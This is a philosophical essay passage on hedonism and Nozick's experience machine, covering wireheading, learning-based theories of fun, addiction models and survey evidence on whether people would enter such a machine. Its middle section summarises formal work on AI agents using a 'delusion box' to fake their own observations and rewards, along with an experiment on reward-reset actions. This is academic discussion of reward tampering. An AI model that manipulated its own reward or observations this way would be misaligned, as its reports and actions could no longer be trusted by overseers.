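Fred Feldman has described a truth-adjusted hedonism, on which a pleasure counts for more if the person takes it in something true. If pleasures in false things counted half as much, a scripted machine would have to give Ruth more than twice as much pleasure as her real life to be worth entering. Oddly, this seems to count against the scripted machine more than against the stimulator, because the scripted machine would make her pleased about friends who do not exist, while on the stimulator she might be pleased only about a warm feeling, which she really has.

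### Varied bliss

Under Bramble's conditions, the first minute on a direct stimulator could improve Ruth's life, because it might give her a new kind of pleasure or a familiar kind at a greater strength than she has felt before. The next forty years on it would add nothing in themselves, so a non-repeatable hedonist should try the stimulator once and then leave.

The sceptic can offer a stimulator with more variety. In *Wireheading Done Right*, the blogger Andrés Gómez Emilsson distinguishes three kinds of euphoria. People get the fast kind from exercise, stimulants or expecting something great to happen soon, and the slow kind from massage, opioids or hugging someone they love. The spiritual kind comes from philosophical thinking, meditation or psychedelic drugs. He thinks pursuing any one of them alone goes wrong. Stimulants and opioids work less well with each use and leave users in the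 opposite mood afterwards. Electrodes apparently avoid both problems, but some users neglect everything else. Fast euphoria also reinforces whatever the person is doing, so people on stimulants may repeat one pleasant task for tens of hours.

He proposes rewiring the brain so that feeling one kind of euphoria temporarily weakens the brain's response to it and makes another kind easier to feel. His imaginary friends Leona and Link are full of energy in the morning, creative and spiritual in the afternoon, and blissfully relaxed at night. They feel wonderful all day but never feel compelled to stay in one state for long.

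Suppose each of Leona's three daily euphorias is a different kind of pleasure with a strength of 9. Her first day is worth 27, whether we add up all pleasures or count each kind once. After a year, her total is 9,855 on Bentham's sum but still 27 if each kind counts once. Rotating the euphorias may protect her from boredom and addiction, but it gives her no new pleasures after the first day. Gómez Emilsson also wants people like her to keep learning and to explore states of consciousness that nobody has felt before. If there are very many such states, exploring them could satisfy a non-repeatable hedonist for a long time, but nobody knows how many there are, and the rewiring does not exist.

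Leona and Link also keep their friends and their work, and need an accurate picture of the world. Ruth could accept the rewiring and still fly to Tbilisi. The proposal shows that someone might reasonably want to alter her reward system, but gives her no reason to exchange her life for a machine.

### Whether the pleasures of love need love

Bramble thinks a hedonist may have a good reason to refuse Nozick's machine. It might be unable to supply the pleasures of love and friendship over many years, which he counts among the most intense and varied. He argues that people who don't truly love someone can't keep up the right behaviour for long. They are too impatient with her or too patient, and they miss chances to comfort or amuse her. She may never notice what is wrong, but her experience is poorer for it.

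Bramble doubts that even skilled actors could do better. In the film *The Truman Show*, Truman Burbank has grown up on a television set among actors, and he is drawn at once to the one woman who really cares about him. Bramble says that nobody in Nozick's machine loves its user. The film is weak evidence, since its writers decided how Truman would feel. Bramble points out that many people would happily enter a communal machine with their friends, and that people commonly say they would enter Nozick's if they had no friends or faced solitary confinement. He thinks this is hard to explain if people fear losing contact with reality in general. But someone who cared about her friends for their own sake would give the same answers, so these answers do not show that she would miss the pleasure rather than her friends.

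A sufficiently clever machine might work out how a loving friend would behave, and Bramble concedes that it would then be best to plug in. He admits that this may not seem right, but thinks our reactions are worth very little until we have a clear idea of how a machine could work this out.

Bramble therefore describes a case where the method is clear. The Same-Experiences Machine calculates how the whole universe would have gone if Ruth had stayed outside, and then gives her exactly the experiences she would have had, over the same period. Bramble assumes that the universe is deterministic, so that the calculation has a definite answer. Ruth would get every pleasure of friendship she would have had outside. Bramble thinks that entering the machine makes no difference to her well-being, although he accepts that not everyone will agree.

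The sceptic gains little from this machine. It gives Ruth exactly as much pleasure as she would have had anyway, so even a hedonist has no reason to enter. To make it attractive, the sceptic would have to improve the programme, and would then need another way to work out how her friends would behave in events that never happened.

In his survey of the debate, Bramble also mentions that the machine could offer so many other pleasures that a hedonist would have reason to refuse it only if nothing could make up for the missing ones. Bentham's sum does not allow for such irreplaceable pleasures, because enough of one pleasure outweighs any fixed amount of another. Non-repeatable hedonism does better, since no number of identical afternoons in the sun can replace a missing kind of pleasure. But Bramble gives no rule for weighing one missing kind against a hundred new ones.

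He limits his claim to artificial characters that are not real conscious selves. If Ruth entered a simulated world with her friends, or met conscious people there who came to love her, the argument would no longer apply. She might find more kinds of pleasure inside than outside, and a non-repeatable hedonist should accept the machine.

### Learning and the delusion box

If fun is a reward for learning, as Schmidhuber holds, a direct stimulator soon stops being fun. Once Ruth has noticed that every moment is the same, she has nothing more to learn. A scripted machine would stay fun for longer, because people also learn from books and films, which are scripted too. But she could not test a guess by trying something outside the script. A simulated world suits a learner best, since its designers could keep the puzzles just within her reach. It would become dull if she worked out everything about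 it, but that may take a very long time, since no player has exhausted even chess, which has only a few rules.

The sceptic could try to fake the reward for learning by having his device send Ruth the signal for 300 saved bits when she has saved none. She would accept the device if she wanted the signal, but not if she wanted to understand something.

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied a formal version of this choice in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They imagined an agent that can use a "delusion box", which runs a program supplied by the agent to alter its observations before they reach it. Bill Hibbard describes their four agents in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011).

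| Agent | What it wants | Does it use the box? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | High reward | Yes | The box can show the maximum reward at every step |
| Goal-seeking | To reach a goal quickly | Yes | The box can make the goal appear at once |
| Prediction-seeking | To predict its observations correctly | Yes | Observations from the box are easier to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations it could not predict | Not consistently | It already knows the program in the box |

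The knowledge-seeking agent has the utility function

u(h) = −ρ(h)

where h is the history of its actions and observations up to a fixed date, and ρ(h) is the probability it gave to that history. It therefore wants to end up with a history it thought unlikely. Suppose it will see three pictures, each black or white, and considers all eight possible sequences equally likely. Whichever one it sees, its utility is −1/8. If it programs the box to show only white pictures, it knows what is coming, so ρ is 1 and its utility is −1. It prefers to look at the world.

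A random box that produced all eight sequences with equal probability would remove this advantage, because it would also give a utility of −1/8. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) therefore makes the result depend on the box being unable to do this and on the agent being unable to predict the environment. Like the programs that stopped to watch a noisy television, the knowledge-seeking agent can be attracted to randomness. Hibbard also notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments, though formal, are not complete proofs.

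The goal-seeking agent matters most for the charge against Ruth. It wants something other than reward, yet still uses the box because its goal concerns what it will observe. If Ruth wanted only to see Lisbon around her, a scripted machine would be the quickest way to achieve that. She has a reason to refuse only if she wants something that her own observations can't guarantee, such as actually being in Lisbon. So the sceptic could be wrong that she wants only pleasure and still be right that she should accept a machine.

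### Surprises that never run out

Gershman's agent pursues expected prediction error, so a steady stimulator stops attracting it once the agent can predict how good the stimulation is. A simulated world would attract the agent for as long as some goals there were better than it predicted. A scripted machine could also keep attracting it with a well-planned series of pleasant surprises.

The sceptic could also raise the payoff continually, since people seem to like improvement. Nozick thought that most of us would prefer a life of growing happiness to one of declining happiness with the same total, and Gershman cites experiments in which people preferred rising payments even when that meant earning less overall. But, as with the treats that had to keep growing, the increases would end when the device reached the strongest signal her brain can carry.

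Lowering her expectations would work better. A device could serve her the same treat, worth 10, every day and reset her expectation to 0 every night. Her errors would total 70 after a week and keep growing, whereas in the earlier example, without resets, the total never exceeded 20. The sceptic's nightly erasure of Lisbon would have the same effect.

Gershman says his agent is hard to fool in this way, because declaring everything rewarding or learning slowly would not benefit it. But these points apply to an agent that has to find its own rewards. If a device serves the treat whatever she expects, a low expectation does her no harm. Each reset would raise the treat's score from 2.5 back to 10 in Gershman's mixture of value and expected error.

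The mathematics shows where the protection fails. Gershman's result, that the errors sum to V − V̂, assumes that the estimates stay fixed. If they can change, the sum becomes

total expected error = V(s) − V̂(s) + discounted sum of later cuts in the estimates

where an increase counts as a negative cut. The last term rewards anything that makes the agent expect less. Gershman's agent ignores that term, because it treats its estimates as fixed when it chooses a goal. It would enter the device only if it happened to underestimate it. An agent that could foresee the nightly resets would have a reason to enter and stay, so the agent's resistance depends on its failure to foresee changes in its own expectations.

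### Cocaine and errors that learning cannot cancel

A drug might increase the error signal without changing either the payoff or the expectation. In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), David Redish modelled cocaine and similar drugs, which raise dopamine levels directly. He gave each dose an extra effect D on the prediction error:

δ = max(ordinary error + D, D)

However much the user expects, the error is never smaller than D. Suppose a dose is worth 10, D is 2, and the user's expectation rises by half of each error. With an ordinary treat worth 10, her expectation would stop rising once it reached 10. The drug still produces an error of 2 at that point, so her expectation rises to 11, then 12, and so on without limit, even though the dose is still worth only 10. In the model, this growing expectation eventually makes the drug more attractive than anything else.

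The drug would suit an agent that wanted the error signal itself, because the signal would never run out. An agent that wanted things to turn out better than it expected should refuse the drug, because its estimate V̂ would soon be higher than the true value V, and every dose would in fact be worse than it expected.

Redish's model predicts that cocaine prevents blocking, in which rats fail to learn about a tone added to a familiar light. But in *Blocking of Conditioning to a Cocaine-Paired Stimulus* (2007), Leigh Panlilio, Eric Thorndike and Charles Schindler reported that blocking did occur in rats that received cocaine. In *Learning That a Cocaine Reward Is Smaller Than Expected* (2010), Katherine Marks and colleagues trained rats to press two levers that each delivered a large dose, then reduced the dose from one of them. The rats' preference for that lever fell, so receiving less cocaine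 than expected could lower their expectations.

A later experiment found no blocking in the rats that responded most for nicotine, so Redish's model may be true of some drugs or some animals. For cocaine, the evidence suggests that learning can cancel the prediction error. A more precise device might still produce an error that learning cannot cancel, as Steinberg's experiment with dopamine neurons suggests, but nobody has shown that such an effect would last a lifetime.

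### What a reward favours and what a learner does

An agent may not learn the behaviour that would best achieve its aim. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained simulated agents to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents also had three growing needs, to explore, to grasp and to open, and received a reward whenever these needs fell. When Metoyer added an action that reset all three needs to zero, the agents learned to solve the task in only 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. Yet solving the task could still earn more reward. An agent that never reached the goal could earn at most 0.75 per episode, while Metoyer later calculated that the best routes he checked, on 200 sampled layouts, earned at least 1.46. Those routes used the reset once or twice and still solved the task. Metoyer concludes that the agents failed to learn the task rather than that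 they learned to tamper, because their choices stayed close to random and in some settings they reset less often than chance would predict. Subtracting 0.1 from the reward for each reset restored success in all 20 runs where he tried it.

If Ruth learned as these agents did, an easy-to-press button in her pocket could ruin her music even if her best plan was to press it at breakfast and then practise. So if people with such a button abandoned everything else, that would not show that doing so best served their aims.

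### Real effects and real people

LessWrong's account of fun requires love, learning and challenge as well as pleasure, so someone who lives by it would refuse a stimulator. She would also refuse a scripted machine, where she might seem to win a race but would have no rivals and no chance of losing. Nozick's result machine would not satisfy her either, because it would remove the challenge even though its effects would be real.

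A simulated world is harder for her to refuse. She could face real difficulties there and make real discoveries, since a mathematical proof is just as valid if she finds it inside. But she would be alone, and nothing she did would help anyone. In *Emotional Involvement* (2009), Yudkowsky wrote that destroying an evil empire in a video game probably feels nothing like the triumph of saving the real world.

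Most of these objections disappear if she enters the machine with other people. Two people who meet only in a simulation can still be friends, teach and comfort each other, and beat each other at chess. Nozick would object that they had lost contact with any deeper reality. A follower of fun theory could accept that loss if the people inside had lasting effects on one another, though she would have a reason to leave if people outside needed her help.

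The table shows whether a person with a given aim should spend the rest of her life with each device, assuming it works as promised. Only a follower of Bentham would clearly choose a steady direct stimulator, the device the sceptic has in mind for Ruth.

| Pursuit | Direct stimulator | Scripted experience machine | Simulated world, alone | Simulated world, with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total-pleasure hedonism | Yes, if it gives the largest total | Only if it gives the largest total | Only if it gives the largest total | Only if it gives the largest total |
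| Non-repeatable hedonism | No, but worth trying once | Only if its new pleasures make up for those of love | Only if its new pleasures make up for those of love | Yes, if it offers more kinds of pleasure than life outside |
| Learning progress | No, unless she wants only the signal | Only while the script has more to teach than the world | Yes, while she learns more there than outside | Yes, and other people give her more to learn |
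| Expected prediction error | Not if it is steady; yes if she foresees that it will keep lowering her expectations | While it keeps beating her expectations | While it has goals that she underrates | While it has goals that she underrates |
| Fun theory | No | No | No, because it lacks other people and effects on them | Possibly, if actions there have lasting effects on people |

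## What refusing the experience machine shows

Most people say they would refuse Nozick's experience machine, and Ruth may well say the same. Her refusal might show that she wants something besides pleasant experience, which would make line 1 of the charge false of her. It might also show that something besides pleasant experience is good for her, which would make hedonism about well-being false. Philosophers used to think this second conclusion followed easily. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers 2014) lists twenty-eight scholars who treated the thought experiment as a refutation of hedonism. Since about 2010, several surveys have led specialists to doubt that it is one.

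### The inference

In steps, the argument from refusal is this:

1. Most people would refuse to spend their lives on an experience machine, even though it would give them more pleasure than life outside.
2. The best explanation is that they want contact with reality for its own sake.
3. The best explanation of why so many people want this is that contact with reality is good for them in itself.
4. So something besides pleasure and pain makes lives go well or badly, and hedonism about well-being is false.

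If step 2 is right, line 1 is false of the people who refuse, even if step 3 is wrong. Some versions of the argument leave out the word "explanation" and infer what is good directly from what most people value. Lorenzo Buscicchi, who wrote the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the machine, rejects those versions. Most people value wealth, but it doesn't follow that a monk who doesn't care about it is making a mistake.

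Step 3 also has an alternative that conflicts with hedonism at least as much. Perhaps contact with reality is good only for people who want it, because a person's good consists in getting what she wants. Ruth would then be right to refuse the machine, and the minority who want to enter would be right to accept it.

Most people surveyed do refuse the machine, as step 1 says. When Weijers gave Nozick's 1974 scenario to 79 first-year students of marketing and philosophy, 66 of them (84 per cent) preferred reality. David Bourget and David Chalmers report a similar result for professional philosophers in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023). In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 77 per cent of those who answered the question would stay out and 13 per cent would enter.

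But many people who refuse don't accept the scenario as described. Among the students who refused in Weijers's survey, 34 per cent gave reasons that the scenario rules out, such as a worry that the machine would break down. Nine per cent said something like "getting out every two years would be depressing". A hedonist could give that reason, and it doesn't apply to Nozick's 1989 version, where people enter for life. Neither group's answers support step 2.

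Training in philosophy doesn't seem to make people much better at judging the scenario. Buscicchi describes a study by Guido Löhr, *The Experience Machine and the Expertise Defense* (2019), which compared philosophers with lay people on several versions of it. The philosophers' answers were only slightly more consistent. Of those who chose reality, 46 per cent of the philosophers and 39 per cent of the lay people had ignored part of the scenario or added something to it. One philosopher, for example, answered that a girlfriend would be sad. These results make it hard to treat the PhilPapers majority as expert judgment.

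Answers about girlfriends and children are evidence against line 1 but not against hedonism about well-being. A man who refuses because his children need him isn't aiming only at his own pleasure, so line 1 is false of him. But he may still believe that he would be better off on the machine and is giving that up for them.

### Changing the scenario

Researchers have tried to separate these motives by changing the scenario. In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, De Brigard (2010) asked students to imagine learning that they had been connected to a machine by mistake and had spent their whole lives in it. They could disconnect, or stay and forget the conversation. One group learned nothing about their real lives, another learned that they were in a maximum-security prison, and a third learned that they were multimillionaire artists living in Monaco. According to The Chronicle of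 Higher Education, none of the students had previously been exposed to philosophy.

Weijers asked his students about a stranger called Boris, who has just found out that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for good, and he won't remember choosing. Weijers told the students to ignore the effects on Boris's family and society, and to say what would be best for Boris.

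Weijers (2018) reported two further surveys of Americans recruited online in a talk, *Experience Machine Experiments*. In both, a person gets a one-time offer to live permanently in a machine, where life is healthier, "vastly more enjoyable and varied", and full of improved versions of her favourite people, none of them real. In the second survey, all her friends and relatives have already left for machines of their own, and she will never have contact with them again.

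| Scenario | Number of people | Share choosing the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Enter Nozick's machine | 79 | 16% |
| Stay in a machine; real life is in prison | 24 | 87% |
| Stay in a machine; real life not described | 24 | 46% |
| Stay in a machine; real life is in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Boris, who has lived half his life in each | about 80 | 55% |
| Enter a more enjoyable machine | 140 | 42% |
| Enter the same machine after friends and family have left | 101 | 68% |

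The rows can be compared only roughly, because the samples and wording differ. In Weijers's own two tests of entering a machine, 16 and 42 per cent chose to enter, and the second group were adults who had all passed attention checks. Still, the share choosing the machine varies too widely to support the claim that a fixed proportion of people prefer reality.

### Attachment to the life one has

De Brigard concluded that people dislike abandoning the life they have had, whether it is virtual or real. Status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are, would explain why most people who imagine being outside a machine want to stay outside, while many who imagine being inside want to stay inside.

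Status quo bias can't be the whole explanation, because it gives people the same reason to stay whatever life outside the machine would be like. In De Brigard's study, 21 of 24 students said they would stay if the alternative was prison, but only 12 of 24 if it was Monaco. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, takes this as evidence that many people value both pleasure and reality, and give pleasure more weight. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience machines, conflicting intuitions*, similarly proposes that people answer these questions by calculating pay-offs and trade-offs.

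Some algebra shows how little the reversed scenario proves. Suppose the machine offers a person pleasure worth M, and life outside offers pleasure worth L. Contact with reality is worth R to her, and keeping the life she already has is worth K. Then:

from outside, she enters if M > L + R + K

from inside, she stays if M + K > L + R

Let M be 10 and L be 6. A woman for whom R is 3 and K is 2 will refuse to enter, because entering is worth 10 to her and staying out is worth 6 + 3 + 2 = 11. Once inside, she will refuse to leave, because staying is worth 10 + 2 = 12 and leaving is worth 6 + 3 = 9. A woman who gives reality no weight, with R at 0 and K at 5, will make the same two choices. Refusing both to enter and to leave therefore shows that K is greater than zero, but R could be anything from zero to a fairly large number.

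An earlier run of Weijers's survey, in 2011, gives some idea of the size of K. When a stranger was offered a place in a machine, 45 of 93 students (48 per cent) thought he should take it. When he had already lived half his life in one, 75 of 124 (60 per cent) thought so. The 12-point difference might be chance, and even if it isn't, some of it may come from the news that his best experiences had been in the machine.

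Calling this a "bias" also implies that attachment to one's own life is irrational, but leaving De Brigard's machine would mean losing everyone the student had ever known. According to Weijers, the philosopher Basil Smith raised this objection in 2011 and tested a similar scenario on a broader sample. When Smith emphasised that people would have to start a new life in reality, 71 per cent chose to stay, compared with 59 per cent in a follow-up by De Brigard that emphasised this less. A woman who stays with her husband although she might enjoy life slightly more with someone else isn't making a mistake in reasoning, and people may be attached to their whole life in the same way.

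So the status quo explanation helps hedonists about well-being more than it helps the sceptic. It weakens step 2 by weakening the evidence that people want reality. But if the students who turned down Monaco gave up pleasure to keep their own friends and projects, they wanted something besides pleasure, and line 1 is false of them too.

The sceptic can reply that the students who stayed weren't giving up any pleasure. Anyone who left would remember and grieve for her lost friends. In De Brigard's script, quoted in the blog post *A response to experience machine* (2022), the visitor also says that any unpleasantness so far was preparation for a greater pleasure. A student who believed him might have stayed to get it. We can't tell from the study how much pleasure the students expected from either choice.

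In a more recent chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) adds risk aversion to the possible explanations. He also points to Second Life, an online virtual world where some users find meaning and fulfilment. This is good evidence that people can value a life in a simulation. But real people control most of the other characters in Second Life, so it resembles the simulated world Ruth could enter with her friends, not the machine she would enter alone.

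### Friends, and pills

The last two rows of the table isolate the effect of other people better than any of the earlier surveys do. Acceptance rose by 26 points when the person's friends and family had already gone. Many people, then, value the real world mainly for the company of particular people in it.

Bramble doubted that a machine could supply the pleasures of love, but respondents read in Weijers's scenario that this one would, and that life inside would be much more enjoyable. Anyone who believed this and still refused while her friends were outside chose them over more pleasure. However, the respondents may not have believed it, and their friends' departure would also have made the real world lonelier and less pleasant. The 32 per cent who still refused after that had no friends or family to stay for, so they are more likely to be people who want reality itself.

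Weijers also found that people who had felt more depressed in the past week were more likely to accept the first offer, which makes sense if people weigh the machine's pleasures against those of their present lives. People with more interest in virtual reality were also more likely to accept, and they may distrust the device less. He warned that he had tested many variables without correcting for how many he tested, so either pattern could be due to chance.

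Buscicchi reports that 29 per cent of participants in Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven's *Nozick's Experience Machine* (2018) accepted a machine, while 53 per cent accepted a pill that would give them pleasant experiences. Distrust of the device might also explain this difference, since people take pills every day, whereas tanks and electrodes belong to science fiction. But the pill also differs from the machine in that it makes the user feel much better without changing what she sees or whom she meets. Buscicchi thinks it offers a choice between pleasure and having feelings that suit the situation, rather than between pleasure and reality.

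The result therefore fits both distrust of machines and a wish for contact with reality. Offering people a pill that produces a lifelong illusion would help separate these explanations. If they accepted it as readily as the ordinary pleasure pill, they had probably been objecting to the tank, but if they refused it as often as the machine, they were objecting to the illusion.

### Two lives that feel the same

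Some philosophers avoid these problems by asking nobody to enter anything. Roger Crisp (2006), in *Hedonism Reconsidered*, compares two lives. In one, a person writes a great novel, makes important scientific discoveries, and is brave, witty and loved. The other person has exactly the same experiences from birth to death, but has them inside an experience machine. Eden Lin (2016), in *How to Use the Experience Machine*, uses such a pair to argue against hedonism:

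1. The first life is better for the person who lives it than the second.
2. If hedonism about well-being is true, the two lives are equally good, because they contain the same pleasures and pains.
3. So hedonism about well-being is false.

Status quo bias doesn't affect this argument, because nobody is deciding whether to give up a life. Worries about faulty equipment are irrelevant, since the experiences are identical by stipulation. The argument also doesn't depend on what people want. Bramble would reject premise 1, as his verdict on the Same-Experiences Machine shows.

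Rowland tested a case of this kind on 81 people recruited online. He rewrote Boris's story so that both lives would be equally long and equally happy, and Boris's best experiences so far had been divided evenly between the machine and reality. In this version, 73 of the 81 (90 per cent) said that Boris should choose the real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven gave explanations suggesting that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

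Buscicchi objects that Rowland left out the answer a hedonist would give, that it makes no difference. Rowland defends the result by noting that only one of the 73 wrote that the choice didn't matter, and that people who thought so would have divided roughly equally between the two boxes. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't address what Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems*, call the freebie problem.

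A freebie is a good that someone can have without giving anything up. Suppose a woman is 95 per cent sure that hedonism is true, and thinks that if it is false, contact with reality is worth 10 units of well-being. Choosing the real life for Boris then gives him an expected gain of

0.05 × 10 = 0.5 units

at no cost. She should tick "real life" even though she is almost certain that it won't benefit him. A room full of such people would produce Rowland's result or an even larger majority.

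This is a good objection to Rowland's survey, which asked what Boris should choose. It is weaker against Lin, who asks which life is better for the person who lives it. The woman who is 95 per cent sure of hedonism should answer that the lives are probably equal. But Weijers and Nicholls think a free good interferes with how readers judge such cases, and readers could easily slip from "I'd pick that one" to "that one is better".

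Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who defend hedonism, object that the novelist contributes to the world and the person in the tank doesn't, so readers may be responding to a moral difference. An older example from Shelly Kagan partly answers this objection. A businessman dies happy, believing that his family loved him and his colleagues respected him. In one version he is right, and in the other they were all deceiving him for their own gain. He could have done as much good in either version, yet the deceived man's life seems to have gone worse for him. A hedonist can still suspect that readers are mistaking their disapproval of the deceivers for a judgment about how well the man's life went for him.

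Buscicchi concludes that in a useful test, choosing reality must mean giving up a significant amount of pleasure. Weijers's original question about Boris meets that condition. Philosophers usually cite the 55 per cent who chose the machine for him, but 45 per cent chose reality, where he would enjoy himself far less. His past gave neither option an advantage, and respondents were told to consider only his interests. If people's intuitions were hedonistic, hardly anyone should have chosen reality. Some may have distrusted the machine, and Weijers claims only that the scenario provides no strong evidence for or against theories like hedonism. But the result is at least as much a problem for hedonists as for their critics.

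### Where the preference for reality came from

Hedonists can accept that people prefer reality and explain the preference in terms of pleasure. Matthew Silverstein argued in *In Defense of Happiness* (2000) that the desire for pleasure is central to human motivation and shapes every other desire. People who keep in touch with reality usually enjoy their lives more than those who deceive themselves, so they come to want reality. In the thought experiment, reality no longer leads to more pleasure, but the desire for it remains. Step 3 would then be unnecessary, because pleasure would explain the preference without our having to suppose that reality is good.

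Buscicchi answers that this depends on psychological hedonism, and that people who refuse the machine are an apparent counterexample to that theory. Silverstein would have to say that they are unconsciously seeking pleasure while consciously choosing less of it. Buscicchi finds a weaker claim more plausible, that some people refuse because the thought of climbing into the tank is unpleasant now, just as people put off going to the dentist. Nobody has measured how much this unpleasantness contributes to people's refusals.

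Silverstein's argument could work without psychological hedonism if its claim were only that pleasure had formed the desire for reality. But where a desire came from doesn't settle what it is a desire for, as with Turner's account of reward in learning programs. The revised argument might defend hedonism about well-being, but it wouldn't help the sceptic support line 1.

Sharon Hewitt Rawlette's defence has the same effect. In *What do our intuitions about the experience machine really tell us about hedonism?* (2010), she argues that people in the actual world may get the most pleasure by treating some other things as ends in themselves. Crisp makes a similar point using the paradox of hedonism. A hedonist could therefore approve of people's attachment to reality and expect them to refuse the machine, without conceding that reality is good in itself. But this defence requires that people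 really want things other than pleasure, which the sceptic denies in Ruth's case.

Hedonists also have to explain why a desire's origin should discredit the desire for reality but not the desire for pleasure. Natural selection presumably gave people a taste for pleasure because it led their ancestors to food, warmth and mates. If a preference that exists because it was useful is no evidence of value, the preference for pleasure isn't evidence either. Hedonists usually reply that they don't need to infer that pleasure is good from the fact that people want it, because anyone who feels pleasure can tell that it is good. But someone may find it just as obvious that the deceived businessman has been unlucky, and hedonists then need a reason to accept the conviction about pleasure and reject the one about the businessman.

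### Pure pleasure and new pleasures

All of these machines offer much more than pleasure. Inglis (2021), in *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, objects that Nozick's machine offers a rich life with many opportunities, perhaps including the pursuit of truth and beauty, so accepting it wouldn't make someone a hedonist. Inglis therefore described a world where every sentient being is on a machine that produces a constant, heroin-like high without any scenes or events. Only 5.3 per cent of the students surveyed at a Chinese university said this was "a good future that we should desire to achieve".

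This is a direct stimulator, and the students rejected it even more firmly than other groups had rejected the experience machine. But Inglis asked them about a future for everyone, which invites moral judgement, rather than what each would choose for herself. Buscicchi adds that some may have imagined being bored or been disgusted by the heroin-like bliss. The pleasure pill was far more popular, although it too works directly on how people feel. The most likely reason is that someone who takes the pill can keep the rest of her life, but the two studies differ in so many other ways that the comparison is only suggestive.

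None of these studies varies novelty on its own. Weijers's machines are both more enjoyable and more varied, so people who accept them could want either. Inglis's machine removes scenes, variety, other people and contact with reality, so people who reject it could be objecting to the loss of any of these. The surveys are therefore better evidence about attitudes to reality and illusion than about the choice between new pleasures and raw signals.

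A survey closer to Ruth's case would offer a choice between two machines, so that neither option had the advantage of being real. One machine would repeat a single perfect evening forever, and the pleasure would never fade or become boring. The other would provide a new evening every day, each with a pleasure unlike any before it but a little weaker than that of the perfect evening. A follower of Bentham should choose the first machine and a follower of Bramble the second. If Ruth believed the descriptions and chose the second, she would be turning down the stronger signal, and neither a love of reality nor a duty to her friends could explain her choice.
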